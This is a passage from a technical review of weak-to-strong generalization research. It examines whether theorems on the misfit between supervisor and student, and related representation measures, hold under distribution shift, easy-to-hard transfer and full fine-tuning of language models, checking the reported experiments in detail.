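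Independent sampling matters when a theorem extends a result from a finite training set to all inputs, as the second theorem of Charikar and colleagues does. The usual argument, called uniform convergence, is that with enough independent examples, the misfit on the sample is close to the true misfit for every function in the class at once, so the best fit to the sample is nearly the best fit overall. Examples that resemble each other weaken this argument. If 10,000 examples come in groups of ten near-copies, they are about as informative as 1,000 independent ones, and the theorem's error term (C/n)^¼ becomes about 1.8 times as large.

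The theorem also assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution, and extra data can't correct a mismatch. In the misfit inequality, the supervisor's error, the misfit and the student's error are all averages over the same distribution of inputs.

Suppose 80% of the training inputs are of a common kind and 20% are of a rare kind. The right answer is always 0, but the supervisor answers 1 on common inputs and 0 on rare ones. The student answers t on common inputs and 2t on rare ones, where t can be any number. The class of such functions is convex and contains the truth, at t = 0. On the training mix, the best fit to the supervisor is t = 0.5. The supervisor's squared error is then 0.8, the misfit is 0.4 and the student's error is 0.4, as the theorem requires.

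If half of the test inputs are rare, however, the supervisor's error is 0.5 and the student's is 0.625. The student does worse because the best fit reduced the error on common inputs by allowing a large error on rare ones, which now make up half the data.

The misfit theorem still holds if the supervisor learned from different data, because the theorem allows any function as supervisor. It only requires the student's training and test inputs to come from the same distribution. In the linear theory of Dong and colleagues, the supervisor's data matter too, because the theory calculates the supervisor's error from them. The neighbourhood theory of Lang and colleagues lets the inputs with weak labels differ from those without, but requires enough neighbours to connect the two groups.

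### What the standard experiments leave untested

Burns and colleagues designed their experiments so that these conditions largely held. On the language tasks, they took the examples for the supervisor, the student and the test from the same dataset and balanced the answers in each set. The chess puzzles also came from a single collection, with 50,000 for the supervisor, another 50,000 for the student and 5,000 for testing.

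Some dependence remained, because the yes-or-no examples made from one multiple-choice question stayed in the same half. But the student's test inputs resembled its training inputs in all these experiments, so the gains are not evidence that gains would persist if the test distribution differed from the training distribution.

### When the share of a minority group changes

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* gives an exact analysis of one kind of mismatch between training and test data. A spurious correlation is a link in the data between the answer and something irrelevant to it. In photographs, for example, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. The minority group is the exceptions, such as cows on sand.

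Let a be the minority's share of the supervisor's labelled data, b its share of the student's unlabelled data and t its share of the test data. Both models are linear in fixed features and can express the true task, so the supervisor's errors come only from noise in the labels it learned from. The formulas are simplest when the two models encode the background through unrelated features and the student has unlimited weak labels. Leaving out a factor common to both,

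supervisor's error = p + M(t − a)²

student's error = 1 + M(b − a)²

Here p is at least 2 and grows with the number of background features the supervisor uses. M measures how far apart the two groups are in those features, relative to the spread within each group.

The student's error doesn't depend on t because its features can't represent how the supervisor's mistakes vary with the background. The student averages over the backgrounds in its own training data, so its error is the one the supervisor would make on an average background. That error is smallest when the average background is the same in the student's and the supervisor's training data.

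When the shares match (b = a), the student always has a lower error than the supervisor, but when they differ, its error can be higher even with unlimited data. For example, with a = 0.4, b = 0.1, t = 0.5, p = 2 and M = 20, the supervisor's error is 2.2 and the student's is 2.8. For these shares, the student does worse whenever M is greater than 12.5(p − 1).

Balancing the student's data can therefore increase its error. With the same p and M, if minority examples make up 10% of the supervisor's data and half of the test data, the supervisor's error is 5.2. A student trained on data with the same 10% share has an error of 1, and one trained on balanced data has an error of 4.2. When the two models' background features overlap, the best minority share for the student can differ from the supervisor's.

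The researchers tested these predictions on four image datasets, using ten pairings of five pretrained vision models. They trained some supervisors on balanced data and others on data with the original imbalance, then varied the minority's share of the student's data. The table gives the number of pairings whose gain in average accuracy changed in the predicted direction as that share rose.

| Dataset | Linked attributes | Original minority share | Balanced supervisor: gain rose | Skewed supervisor: gain fell |
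|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird type and background | 5% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | Age and gender | 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | Cat or dog and indoor or outdoor scene | 5% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | Object and background | 0% | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The predictions held in 68 of 80 comparisons, even though the theory is about regression and these are classification tasks. However, the researchers froze the pretrained models and trained only a classification layer, so the students were not fully fine-tuned. A student that can change its features might learn to reproduce the supervisor's reliance on the background, which would remove the averaging that the theory depends on.

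The paper also proposes a remedy that doesn't require anyone to know which examples belong to the minority. After ordinary training, the student trains again on the examples where it is most confident, with a loss that is more forgiving of wrong labels:

loss = (1 − s^q)/q, where s is the probability that the student gives to the weak label

As q approaches zero, the new loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. If s is 0.01, cross-entropy gives a penalty of 4.6, while the new loss with q = 0.7 gives 1.4, so a label to which the student gives a very low probability has less influence.

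Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 cases. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% on BFFHQ to 11.7% on ImageNet-9, and accuracy for the worst-performing group in Waterbirds rose by 21%. When the supervisor's data were skewed and the student's balanced, the confident examples came almost entirely from the majority. Selecting them made the student's data more like the supervisor's, which should help according to the theory. The researchers kept at most 60% of the examples in that setting, so anyone applying the method the same way must know which dataset is skewed. The method also may not carry over to language models, since Burns and colleagues tried the same loss, without the retraining step, and found no improvement over cross-entropy.

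### When the supervisor labels unfamiliar data

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained supervisors on one distribution, then had them label data from another. They trained and tested the student on the second distribution.

In an image experiment, the supervisor learned from ordinary photographs, then labelled corrupted ones for the student. There were 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, and the student did worse than the supervisor on 11 of them. This happened because the supervisor's labels were much worse for corrupted photographs. One supervisor was right on 56% of ordinary photographs but only 5% of those with Gaussian noise. The mismatch in the earlier numerical example can't explain the result, because the student's training and test images had the same corruption.

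With language models, the students still improved on their supervisors, but usually recovered less of the gap. In one test, a Llama model with one billion weights labelled product reviews to train one with eight billion. When the reviewers were the same kind as in the supervisor's training data, accuracy rose from 69.7% for the supervisor to 70.2% for the student, and the PGR was 31%. With new reviewers, accuracy rose from 68.2% to 68.6%, and the PGR was 11%. The gain was nearly the same, but the PGR fell because the ceiling was 4.0 points above the supervisor instead of 1.6.

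The same pattern was stronger in a pair of Qwen models, where the PGR fell from 53% to 30% although the gain rose from 0.9 to 1.35 points. The students in the tests with new reviewers had more training data, which may have hidden some of the harm from the shift.

Jeon and colleagues also propose a method that uses several supervisors. The student first trains on examples where all the supervisors agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. With three supervisors, this raised the Llama student's accuracy on new reviewers from 68.6% to 71.1%. The method relies on some supervisors performing better than others on the new data. As they describe it, the student trains only a linear classifier on frozen features, so this doesn't test full fine-tuning either.

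### From easy examples to hard ones

A supervisor may be reliable on easy examples but not on hard ones. If a developer trains a model on all the examples, the supervisor's mistakes introduce systematic errors. Training only on the easy examples creates a mismatch between training and use. Researchers call this mismatch covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes but the correct answer to each input stays the same.

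Burns and colleagues studied the second option with correct labels. They fine-tuned models on chess puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300, then tested them on puzzles of all difficulties. The ratings are based on how often people solve each puzzle. On average, the fine-tuned models did better than the untuned ones. The improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, but on those rated 2000 or more, the fine-tuned models did no better or slightly worse.

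The ratings are an imperfect guide to what is hard for a model, because they reflect how difficult people find the whole puzzle, while the models had to predict only the first move. For language tasks, Burns and colleagues instead defined an example's difficulty by the smallest model that consistently got it right. Including harder examples generally raised accuracy, even with the same number of examples and every label correct. Large models trained on easy examples still often did well. Training on easy examples can therefore reduce accuracy even without label errors, but the size of the reduction varies.

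In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran a finer-grained test and found less transfer. They estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models and divided six datasets into ten levels. They then fully fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion weights each, on one level at a time and tested them on the others.

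The improvement was largest at neighbouring difficulty levels and shrank as the gap grew. Some models ended up worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions), a 14-billion-weight Qwen model trained on the easiest tenth improved on nearby levels but did poorly on the harder half. Transfer was almost absent on ARC (school science questions) and moderate for Qwen models on GSM8K (arithmetic word problems).

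This is direct evidence about full fine-tuning, though with correct labels. Small training sets may have made the results worse, since a tenth of a dataset was about 76 to 1,200 examples and the models went through them five times. Kordi and colleagues also found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, mostly had little relation to how difficult questions were for the models. Questions that people can label reliably may therefore include some that are hard for the model, which would make the mismatch smaller than human ratings suggest.

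The training method may matter as well. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 simpler instances of multi-step tasks and tested them on more complex ones. Reinforcement learning transferred best. Plain supervised fine-tuning, the method closest to standard weak-to-strong training, was the only one that didn't improve results on the complex instances.

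### When each word depends on the last

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the text so far. The tokens in an answer are therefore not independent examples. A student trained on its supervisor's answers also faces a change of distribution, because it is trained to continue the supervisor's text but in use must continue its own, including any mistakes it has made.

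Suppose the student picks a wrong token 1% of the time when it continues the supervisor's text. Over 100 tokens, that is one mistake on average. If the student instead writes the whole answer itself, and every token after its first mistake is also wrong, the average rises to 37. Real models can recover from some mistakes, so this is a worst case, but we can't rule it out by measuring accuracy on the supervisor's text.

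The theorems described so far are about models that predict a single output for each input, such as a number or the probability of "yes", and they don't cover this feedback. One way to extend them is to treat a whole answer as the output. The examples are then independent as long as the prompts are, even if the tokens within an answer depend strongly on each other.

For generated text, the change in the text so far remains a problem. The KL divergence between two models' answers is a sum over tokens, with the text before each token written by the first model. The misfit in Mulgund and Pabbaraju's theorem, KL(S, W), therefore averages over text that the student writes, while fine-tuning minimises KL(W, S), which averages over text that the supervisor writes, so the two measure mistakes on different inputs.

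The original experiments hardly test this. Chess was the only task in which the models of Burns and colleagues generated an answer, and that answer was a single move. In reward modelling, the supervisor compares two complete replies, so the dependence between tokens is part of the input and does no harm. The distribution changes later, when developers train a chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Those replies may differ from the ones the reward model learned from, but Burns and colleagues did not study that step.

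Jeon and colleagues did test students on replies they wrote themselves. The supervisor model had learned which of two replies was more helpful, and then chose the more harmless reply in each of a new set of pairs. The student trained on those choices, and GPT-4o judged the replies it wrote. The student's win rate was 61.4%, slightly above the supervisor's 59.8% but below the 67.0% of a student trained on correct choices. The experiment didn't measure how mistakes early in a reply affected the rest.

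## Does misfit predict the gain in language models?

The misfit theorem's formula might still predict the gain well under full fine-tuning, even though full fine-tuning breaks several of the theorem's assumptions. If misfit predicted the gain in practice, developers could estimate, without any correct labels, how much a student had improved on its supervisor. The papers that develop the theory test it mostly on students that learn only an output layer on frozen features.

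### Three claims of different strength

The theorem of Charikar and colleagues supports a floor claim, that the gain is at least as large as the misfit. They also propose an equality claim, that the two are about the same size. A weaker ranking claim is that misfit helps rank students or supervisors by gain. This could be true even if the other two claims were false, for example if every gain were half the misfit.

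For squared error, the gain always equals the misfit plus 2c, where c is the cross term from the theorem's proof. An experiment can therefore only show whether c is negative, which would contradict the floor claim, and whether c is small compared with the misfit, as the equality claim requires.

For a linear layer on frozen features, trained on plenty of weak labels, c depends only on what the features miss. Let T₂ and W₂ be the parts of the true task and of the supervisor's function that no linear function of the student's features can express. Then

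misfit = average of W₂²

gain = misfit − 2 × average of T₂W₂

If the student's features can express the whole task, T₂ is zero and the gain equals the misfit. If they can't, the gain is smaller than the misfit whenever the supervisor has learned some of what those features miss. Suppose the true answer is a + c, where a and c are independent features with mean zero and variance one, and the student's only feature is c. A supervisor that outputs 0.5a + c has an error of 0.25. The student learns c and has an error of 1, so the gain is −0.75, although the misfit is 0.25.

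These claims are about loss, not accuracy. For accuracy on yes-or-no questions, the floor claim could hold only if the student never replaced a correct label with a wrong one.

### How misfit can mislead

A student can disagree with its supervisor because it is better or because it is worse. Suppose a supervisor answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. A student that corrects half of the supervisor's mistakes and keeps all its correct answers disagrees with it on 15% of questions and is 15 points more accurate. An untrained student that guesses at random disagrees on about 50% of questions and is about 20 points less accurate than the supervisor. Ranking the two students by misfit would put the untrained one first.

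The theorem applies only to the student that best fits the weak labels, which excludes the untrained student. With a linear layer, a developer can meet this condition by training until the misfit stops falling. During full fine-tuning, however, the misfit may keep falling towards zero, so there is no obvious point at which to measure it.

Even a well-trained student can be worse than its supervisor. Charikar and colleagues showed this by reversing the roles in a synthetic experiment, with an eight-layer network supervising a two-layer one. The supervisor's labels were then nearly correct, and the plot of gain against misfit became a mirror image of the original, with the student losing more accuracy as the misfit grew.

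They got a similar plot without reversing the roles when they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250. The eight-layer student then learned worse features than its two-layer supervisor. In these experiments, misfit measured how far apart the two models were, but not which was better. A developer can interpret misfit as gain only if they already know that the student has the better features.

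A plot of gain against misfit can also show a strong trend for purely arithmetic reasons. The gain is the supervisor's error minus the student's, and the supervisor's error usually adds to the misfit too. Suppose a student ignores its training labels and always has a squared error of 10, while three supervisors have errors of 2, 3 and 4 that are uncorrelated with the student's. The misfits are then 12, 13 and 14, and the gains are −8, −7 and −6. Gain and misfit are perfectly correlated, although the student has learned nothing and is far worse than every supervisor.

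The trend in such a plot is therefore weak evidence. To test the floor claim, we need to check whether the points lie on or above the line where gain equals misfit. To test the ranking claim, we need to check whether misfit predicts the gain better than a simpler quantity, such as model size.

### Tests with squared error

The gain and the misfit agree most closely in the synthetic regression tasks of Charikar and colleagues. For each of 100 tasks, the student fitted a linear layer to 16 frozen features, using 2,000 weak labels. In one version, the features were the exact ones that had generated the true answers. In another, the student had learned its features from earlier tasks. In the third, the researchers had made the features by adding a little noise to the weights of the network that computed the true ones. The gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit in all three versions.

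With the exact features, this result is almost mathematically guaranteed, because T₂ is zero and 2,000 labels are plenty to fit 16 weights. The other two versions are more informative because they show that equality can hold despite small flaws in the features, at least when the supervisor hasn't learned much that the student's features don't capture.

The next experiment used real data on molecules. The student was a linear layer on MolBERT, a 12-layer transformer pretrained for 100 epochs. The supervisors were two-layer transformers pretrained for two epochs, with hidden sizes (the number of features in each layer) from 8 to 96. The tasks came from three datasets of physical properties: ESOL (solubility), Lipop (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat) and FreeSolv.

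Under the floor claim, the gain (the supervisor's error minus the student's) should be at least as large as the misfit. Charikar and colleagues conclude from their plots that misfit accurately characterises the gain, but in the averages they report for each supervisor, the gain was smaller than the misfit for all eight supervisors on all three datasets. It fell short by 0.04 to 0.17 on Lipop, by 1.1 to 3.4 on ESOL and by 0.1 to 6.5 on FreeSolv.

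These results show that the simple inequality, without error terms, can be badly wrong even for a linear layer. They don't contradict the limited-data version of the theorem, which includes those terms. The impossible upper bound of −0.89 discussed earlier came from the ESOL supervisor with hidden size 96. The equality claim is a reasonable approximation on Lipop, where the students' errors were between 1.07 and 1.24, but not on the other two datasets.

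Charikar and colleagues also tested two regression tasks with text. In one, BERT, a language model with 110 million weights, graded essays by school pupils learning English. Each essay had six scores from 1 to 5, for qualities such as grammar and cohesion, and smaller versions of BERT supplied the weak labels. In the other, the large version of CamemBERT, a French language model, rated reviews of French public services from 0 to 4. This student had 335 million weights, and eight smaller French models supplied its labels. The plots largely followed the same trend. The paper gives no table of errors for these tasks, so it is harder to tell how much of the trend is arithmetic.

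### Choosing among supervisors

The molecule experiments also tested a rule for choosing among several supervisors. A developer trains one student on each supervisor's labels, subtracts each student's misfit from its supervisor's error, and deploys the student with the smallest difference. If the theorem's error terms were zero, this difference would be an upper bound on the student's error.

The table compares the rule with ranking the supervisors by hidden size. Charikar and colleagues didn't calculate the rank correlations, but they follow from the averages in their paper. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ranking exactly matched the order of the students' true errors.

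| Dataset | Lowest bound | True error of the chosen student | Lowest true error of any student | Rank correlation, misfit rule | Rank correlation, hidden size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| ESOL | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| FreeSolv | −0.16 | 5.00 | 3.84 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The rule selected the best student on Lipop and ESOL but only the fourth best on FreeSolv. All three correlations are positive, so the bound contains information about the order even where its values are far off. However, choosing the supervisor with the largest hidden size would have selected the same students on Lipop and ESOL and a slightly better one on FreeSolv, with an error of 4.78. Hidden size also ranked the students better than the misfit rule on two of the three datasets.

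The averages cover only three splits of each dataset, and the results varied between them. On ESOL, the best student's error was 1.39 (standard deviation 0.09) and the runner-up's was 1.46 (standard deviation 0.19). With so little data, correctly picking the best student could be partly luck.

A more basic problem is that the rule needs the supervisor's true error. Anyone who has the correct labels to measure it could use them to test the students directly. Without those labels, only the misfit is available, and at best it shows which student gained the most, which need not be the most accurate one. A student that reduces an error from 10 to 6 gains more than one that reduces an error from 3 to 2, but it is still less accurate.

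Charikar and colleagues suggest looking for supervisors that produce large misfits, since large misfits would mean large gains if the theorem held. The experiments with reversed roles show that this is risky, because a large misfit can also mean that the student has failed to learn something its supervisor gets right.

### Language models that classify text

Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested their classification version of the theorem on four of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues used. The smallest GPT-2 model supervised the medium, large and XL versions. They trained only the output layers. The supervisor had a single output layer, trained with ordinary cross-entropy. Each student had a weighted mixture of 100 output layers, trained to minimise KL(S, W), with the arguments in the opposite order from usual.

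Every student ended with a lower test loss than its supervisor. On all four tasks, larger students had larger misfits and lower losses. On three of the tasks, accuracy never fell as student size increased, but the trend didn't hold on the fourth, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

These results support the ranking claim in the form most useful to a developer. With a single supervisor, the student with the largest gain also has the lowest loss, so misfit could identify that student without correct labels. But ranking the three students by size would have given the same order, so the experiment doesn't show that misfit adds anything to what a developer already knows.

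The misfit was consistently larger than the gain, so the claim that the misfit is a floor on the gain did not hold. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute this largely to a failure of realizability. Even students trained on correct labels had a substantial test loss, so the frozen features could not express the true task.

To check this explanation, they measured the losses again, replacing the true answers with the predictions of the best strong model trained on correct labels (the strong ceiling model). The gain then came much closer to the misfit, which supports their explanation. But the gain now measures movement towards the strong ceiling model's answers, including the wrong ones, so a developer still has no guarantee that the student is getting closer to the truth.

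Increasing the number of output layers in the mixture from 1 to 100 reduced the difference between misfit and gain on every language task and on one of two image tasks, although the later increases had little effect. The exception was ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes make the theorem's error term much larger. On the other tasks, the difference was therefore greatest with a single output layer, the student closest to an ordinary linear probe.

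### A limit in both directions

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use misfit to limit how much the student can differ from its supervisor in either direction. (This is a separate paper from the pretraining study by Yao, Wang and colleagues.) For classification, they prove that

|student's loss − supervisor's loss| ≤ C₁ √misfit

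Here C₁ is a positive constant and the misfit is KL(W, S), which ordinary fine-tuning minimises. The result requires neither convexity nor realizability. Like the earlier argument for squared error, it limits the gain of a student that nearly copies its supervisor.

The inequality is too loose to predict the size of the gain, and it doesn't show whether the student is better or worse than its supervisor. If C₁ were 1, a misfit of 0.01 would allow the student's loss to be anywhere from 0.1 lower than the supervisor's to 0.1 higher.

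Yao and colleagues prove a similar limit for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On a yes-or-no task, the calibration errors of student and supervisor can differ by at most

√(1 − e^(−misfit))

In the experiments, the smallest Pythia model had a calibration error of 0.049. With a misfit of 0.01, the limit would allow a student's calibration error anywhere from zero to about 0.15.

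Yao and colleagues ran their language-model experiments on the Pythia family, from 70 million to one billion weights, and the four sizes of GPT-2. The task was to identify the more harmless of two chatbot replies, with 4,000 weakly labelled examples. They added an output layer to each model and trained with KL divergence, but they don't specify which of the models' weights they trained in either the description of the experiment or the training details. They report accuracy and calibration, but no comparison of gain with misfit.

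When the researchers trained some students for more epochs so that they would imitate the supervisor more closely, the students' accuracy fell. GPT-2-XL ended up below the 90.95% accuracy of its supervisor, the smallest GPT-2. A perfect copy would have matched that accuracy, so GPT-2-XL still disagreed with its supervisor on some inputs, and on those it was wrong more often than right. Its misfit was positive, but its gain in accuracy was negative. The theorem concerns loss, so this is not a strict counterexample to the floor claim, but it shows that remaining disagreement can be harmful even after long training.

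The paper's direct comparisons of gain and misfit use synthetic data. As in the experiments of Charikar and colleagues, small networks learned a linear layer on 16 frozen features. The researchers scaled each network's outputs to add up to 1 over all inputs and used KL divergence to compare them. Gain and misfit were nearly equal whether the networks were trained with KL(S, W) or with the usual KL(W, S). However, for the usual direction, the researchers also reversed the measure of error, comparing the model's predictions with the truth instead of the truth with the predictions. We can therefore infer little from this agreement about the test loss that researchers normally report.

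### What is missing for full fine-tuning

None of these four papers compares misfit with gain in a language model whose weights were all trained. Xu and colleagues come closest, because they trained every weight of GPT-2 and Qwen models with up to 14 billion weights, using cross-entropy and several other losses. They measured test loss, accuracy, and the bias and variance of the predictions, but don't report how the gain compared with the misfit.

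Burns and colleagues found that larger, fully fine-tuned students agreed less with their supervisors, which Charikar and colleagues cite as evidence that the gain grows with the misfit. The finding supports the ranking claim for students of different sizes, but it has the same weakness as the GPT-2 experiments, because size alone gives the same order. It also doesn't show whether the gain was as large as the misfit in terms of loss.

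Xu and colleagues found cases where the larger student did worse. When they trained Qwen students with ordinary cross-entropy on labels from a supervisor with 1.8 billion weights, the student with seven billion weights was right on 68.5% of test examples from a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, and the student with 14 billion was right on 66.0%. The smaller student also had the lower test loss on a dataset of Amazon reviews. Xu and colleagues suggest that the larger student may have fitted the weak labels too closely, which would have reduced its misfit and therefore its gain.

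That explanation could be tested by comparing the students' misfits, measured as KL(S, W), the misfit in their inequality for the usual test loss. If the explanation is right, the smaller student should have the larger misfit, and misfit would then have predicted the better student where size did not. Their method already produces the necessary predictions, because it evaluates both supervisor and student on the same test inputs. On the Amazon reviews, they repeated the training on five separate subsets of the data with four random seeds, so one could also measure how much the result varies by chance.

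## Do representation measures predict the gain in language models?

A developer can measure misfit only after training the student. Other researchers try to predict the gain before training, from the pretrained features of the two models or from the examples in the training set. If this worked, a developer could choose a supervisor or a dataset without training a student for every candidate.

### What the supervisor misses and the student can learn

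Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, propose a measure that can be computed without correct labels. For linear models on fixed features, it measures what the student's features can express but the supervisor's can't, because the student copies only the supervisor's mistakes that come from this difference.

To compute it, take n unlabelled inputs from the task. For each model, make a table K of the inner products between the features of every pair of inputs, then calculate

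P = (K/n)(K/n + βI)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix and β is the regularization strength. Multiplying a list of n labels by P gives the part that a linear model on those features would reproduce. If a pattern in the labels matches a feature direction of strength λ, the model reproduces a share λ/(λ + β) of it. With β = 0.1, the share is 90% for a direction of strength 0.9 and 9% for one of strength 0.01.

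Let P_w be this matrix for the supervisor and P_s the one for the student. Applying I − P_w to the correct labels y gives the supervisor's mistakes, and applying P_s to those gives the part that the student copies. Xue and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the strong ceiling model's is approximately

(1/n) ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖²

The proof requires squared error and fixed features. It also assumes that the strong feature directions are much the same in the sample as in the population, and that the remaining directions are weak or evenly spread.

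This formula still contains the correct labels. To remove them, Xue and colleagues use the largest factor by which P_s(I − P_w) can scale any list of labels. This factor lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means the student can copy few of the mistakes the supervisor might make.

The measure takes the worst case over all labels, so it does not depend on the actual task. Suppose the correct answer depends only on feature a, the supervisor has only a, and the student has both a and an unrelated feature b. The supervisor makes no mistakes on this task, but with little regularization the measure is still close to 1, because the supervisor could never learn a task that depended on b.

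### The measure predicts error, which is different from gain

An example from the paper shows what a low value implies. The correct answer is y, and z is an unrelated variable; both have variance one. The supervisor has one useful feature, a mixture of y and z, and learns to output 0.6y + 0.49z. Its error is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. The student's features are y and a very large number of faint noise features. It learns to output 0.6y, with an error of 0.16. The noise features let it match almost every weak label in the training set but have almost no effect on new inputs, so this is another case of benign overfitting.

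The measure is about 0.63 here. With a better supervisor that outputs 0.9y + 0.3z, the measure falls to 0.32, the supervisor's error to 0.10 and the student's to 0.01. The lower measure correctly corresponds to the better student, but the gain also falls, from 0.24 to 0.09. The student does remove a larger share of the supervisor's error, 90% rather than 60%, so in this example the measure would rank the two cases correctly by PGR.

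Xue and colleagues test whether the measure predicts the student's error. In each of three experiments, they keep the student fixed and vary the supervisor.

| Student | Supervisors | Tasks | What training changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Three physical properties of molecules | Output layer |
| NV-Embed-v2, a text-embedding model | 22 other embedding models | Two datasets of moral judgements | Output layer |
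| Qwen-7B | 28 language models with about 60 to 770 million weights | SciQ, Amazon Polarity (product reviews) and Cosmos QA (reading comprehension) | Every weight |

The rank correlation between the measure and the student's error was high in all three experiments. The third is the most relevant because it used a fully fine-tuned language model, which few other tests of a theoretical prediction do. Training followed the procedure of Burns and colleagues, with cross-entropy loss and one pass through the data.

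Full fine-tuning has no fixed representation to put into the formula, so Xue and colleagues used the pretrained models' activations from all layers. Features from the last layer alone gave worse results. This fits the earlier evidence that full fine-tuning uses information that a probe on the final features can't access.

The researchers also had to choose how many activations to include and how large β should be for each model. In the third experiment, they tried these settings separately for each dataset, over ranges that allow 98 combinations, and reported the best result. A developer without correct labels couldn't do this, because finding the best combination requires the students' true errors. The lowest correlation for any combination is therefore a fairer guide, and it was still around 0.6 on all three datasets. With 28 supervisors, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval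 of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. The interval should probably be wider, because many of the supervisors are closely related models (seven belong to the LaMini family).

### Fewer features, and different ones

The theory of Dong and colleagues makes a more precise prediction, about the gain itself. It uses the intrinsic dimensions of the supervisor and student, d_w and d_s, which count the feature directions each model effectively uses, and the overlap between the two sets of directions, d_o, which is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between them. The overlap is zero if the sets are perpendicular, and it equals the smaller dimension if one set contains the other.

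Suppose the supervisor learns from n labels with noise of variance σ², and the student learns from N weak labels. For normally distributed features, the errors due to noise are

supervisor: σ² d_w / (n − d_w − 1)

student: σ² [d_o + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_o)] / (n − d_w − 1)

Only the noise in directions that the student doesn't share averages out as N grows.

With d_w = 200 and d_s = 100, as in the paper's simulations, and with 401 correct labels and 1,000 weak ones, the supervisor's error is σ². The student's error is 0.145σ² with an overlap of 10 and 0.505σ² with an overlap of 90, so it beats its supervisor in both cases. Training the strong model directly on the 401 correct labels would give an error of 0.33σ², which is lower than the student's error with the larger overlap.

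The simulations agreed with these formulas. When Dong and colleagues reduced the label noise to about the size of the error from missing features, the student could fail to improve on its supervisor. Giving the supervisor more correct labels could lower the PGR, even though it made the student more accurate.

In a test on real data, the researchers had models estimate people's ages from 23,708 photographs of faces. The student was a linear probe on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, and the supervisors were five sizes of ResNet, an image classifier. The researchers measured each intrinsic dimension by counting the directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the features. They report that PGR was closely related to the intrinsic dimensions and the overlap.

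However, their estimate of the overlap doesn't measure what the two models' features share. The features have different widths, so the researchers matched them with a random rotation, which can't pair up features that carry the same information. On average, the estimate is d_s d_w / D, where D is the larger width, whatever the models have in common. If d_s is 100, d_w is 200 and D is 2,000, the estimate is about 10, even if the supervisor's features contain all of the student's and the true overlap is 100. The result may reflect intrinsic dimension or feature width, so it doesn't establish that different features help. Xue and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because it compares the two models on the same inputs.

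Dong and colleagues also ran experiments on image and sentiment classification, and they describe the results as supporting the theory. The theory applies to full fine-tuning only under the kernel-regime assumption. The dimensions to measure are then those of the sensitivities of the model's output to every weight.

The two theories seem to imply opposite choices of supervisor. Under Xue and colleagues' measure, the best supervisor has features that cover everything the student can express, while under Dong and colleagues' formula, it shares as little as possible with the student. This is partly because the measure predicts how far the student falls short of its ceiling, and the formula predicts how much it improves on the supervisor. If both models have the same features, the measure is near zero because the student matches its ceiling, and the formula gives no gain because the supervisor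 does equally well. The theories also differ because Dong and colleagues study mistakes caused by noisy labels, while Xue and colleagues assume samples large enough for that noise to average out, leaving mistakes caused by missing features. A developer would need to know which kind of mistake dominates before using either theory to choose a supervisor.

### Examples with both easy and hard patterns

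Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, look for a predictor in the training data. They divide examples by the patterns they contain. A weak model can use easy patterns, while only a strong model can use hard ones. As with the two signals in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, the student can learn the hard patterns from examples that contain both. Shin and colleagues call the share of examples with both patterns the overlap density. (It is unrelated to the overlap between two models' features.)

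No dataset lists its patterns, so the researchers estimate them in two steps:

1. Examples on which the supervisor has low confidence count as hard-only.
2. Each remaining example gets a score, which is the largest inner product, ignoring sign, between its features and those of any hard-only example. High scorers count as having both patterns, and the rest as easy-only.

An algorithm sets both thresholds by looking for a sudden change in the sorted values. The method needs a trained supervisor but no correct labels beyond those used to train it.

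Shin and colleagues prove a version of Lang and colleagues' theorem in which correctly labelled examples with both the easy and hard patterns are neighbours of mislabelled examples with only the hard pattern. The bound depends on how well these two groups connect. The overlap density doesn't appear in it, so the theorem supports the mechanism but doesn't predict how the gain grows with the density.

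The language experiments used 19 datasets, with a Qwen model of 0.5 billion weights supervising a Llama model of 8 billion. The detected density ranged from 13% on PAWS, a paraphrase-detection dataset, to 77% on Amazon Polarity. For each dataset, the researchers built training sets of equal size in which the share of examples with both patterns ranged from 0% to 100%. The student's accuracy generally rose with that share. It approached the strong ceiling on some datasets, ended up close to the supervisor's accuracy on others, and stayed below the supervisor's accuracy on still others.

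The student was a linear probe, so these experiments don't test the measure on a fully fine-tuned student.

Because the researchers changed the data directly, this is stronger evidence of cause than a correlation across models. But raising the share also removed hard-only examples, on which the supervisor is unsure and probably often wrong, so a student might have improved simply because it saw fewer wrong labels. In simulations, Shin and colleagues found that adding easy-only examples, whose labels are mostly right, didn't help the student on hard-only inputs. That supports their explanation, but the simulated data had the two patterns built in.

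The theory is also hard to falsify. Shin and colleagues attribute failures to a shortage of examples with both patterns or to errors in detecting them. Without an independent check on the detection, either explanation can fit any dataset where the student doesn't improve.

#### Choosing data by overlap density

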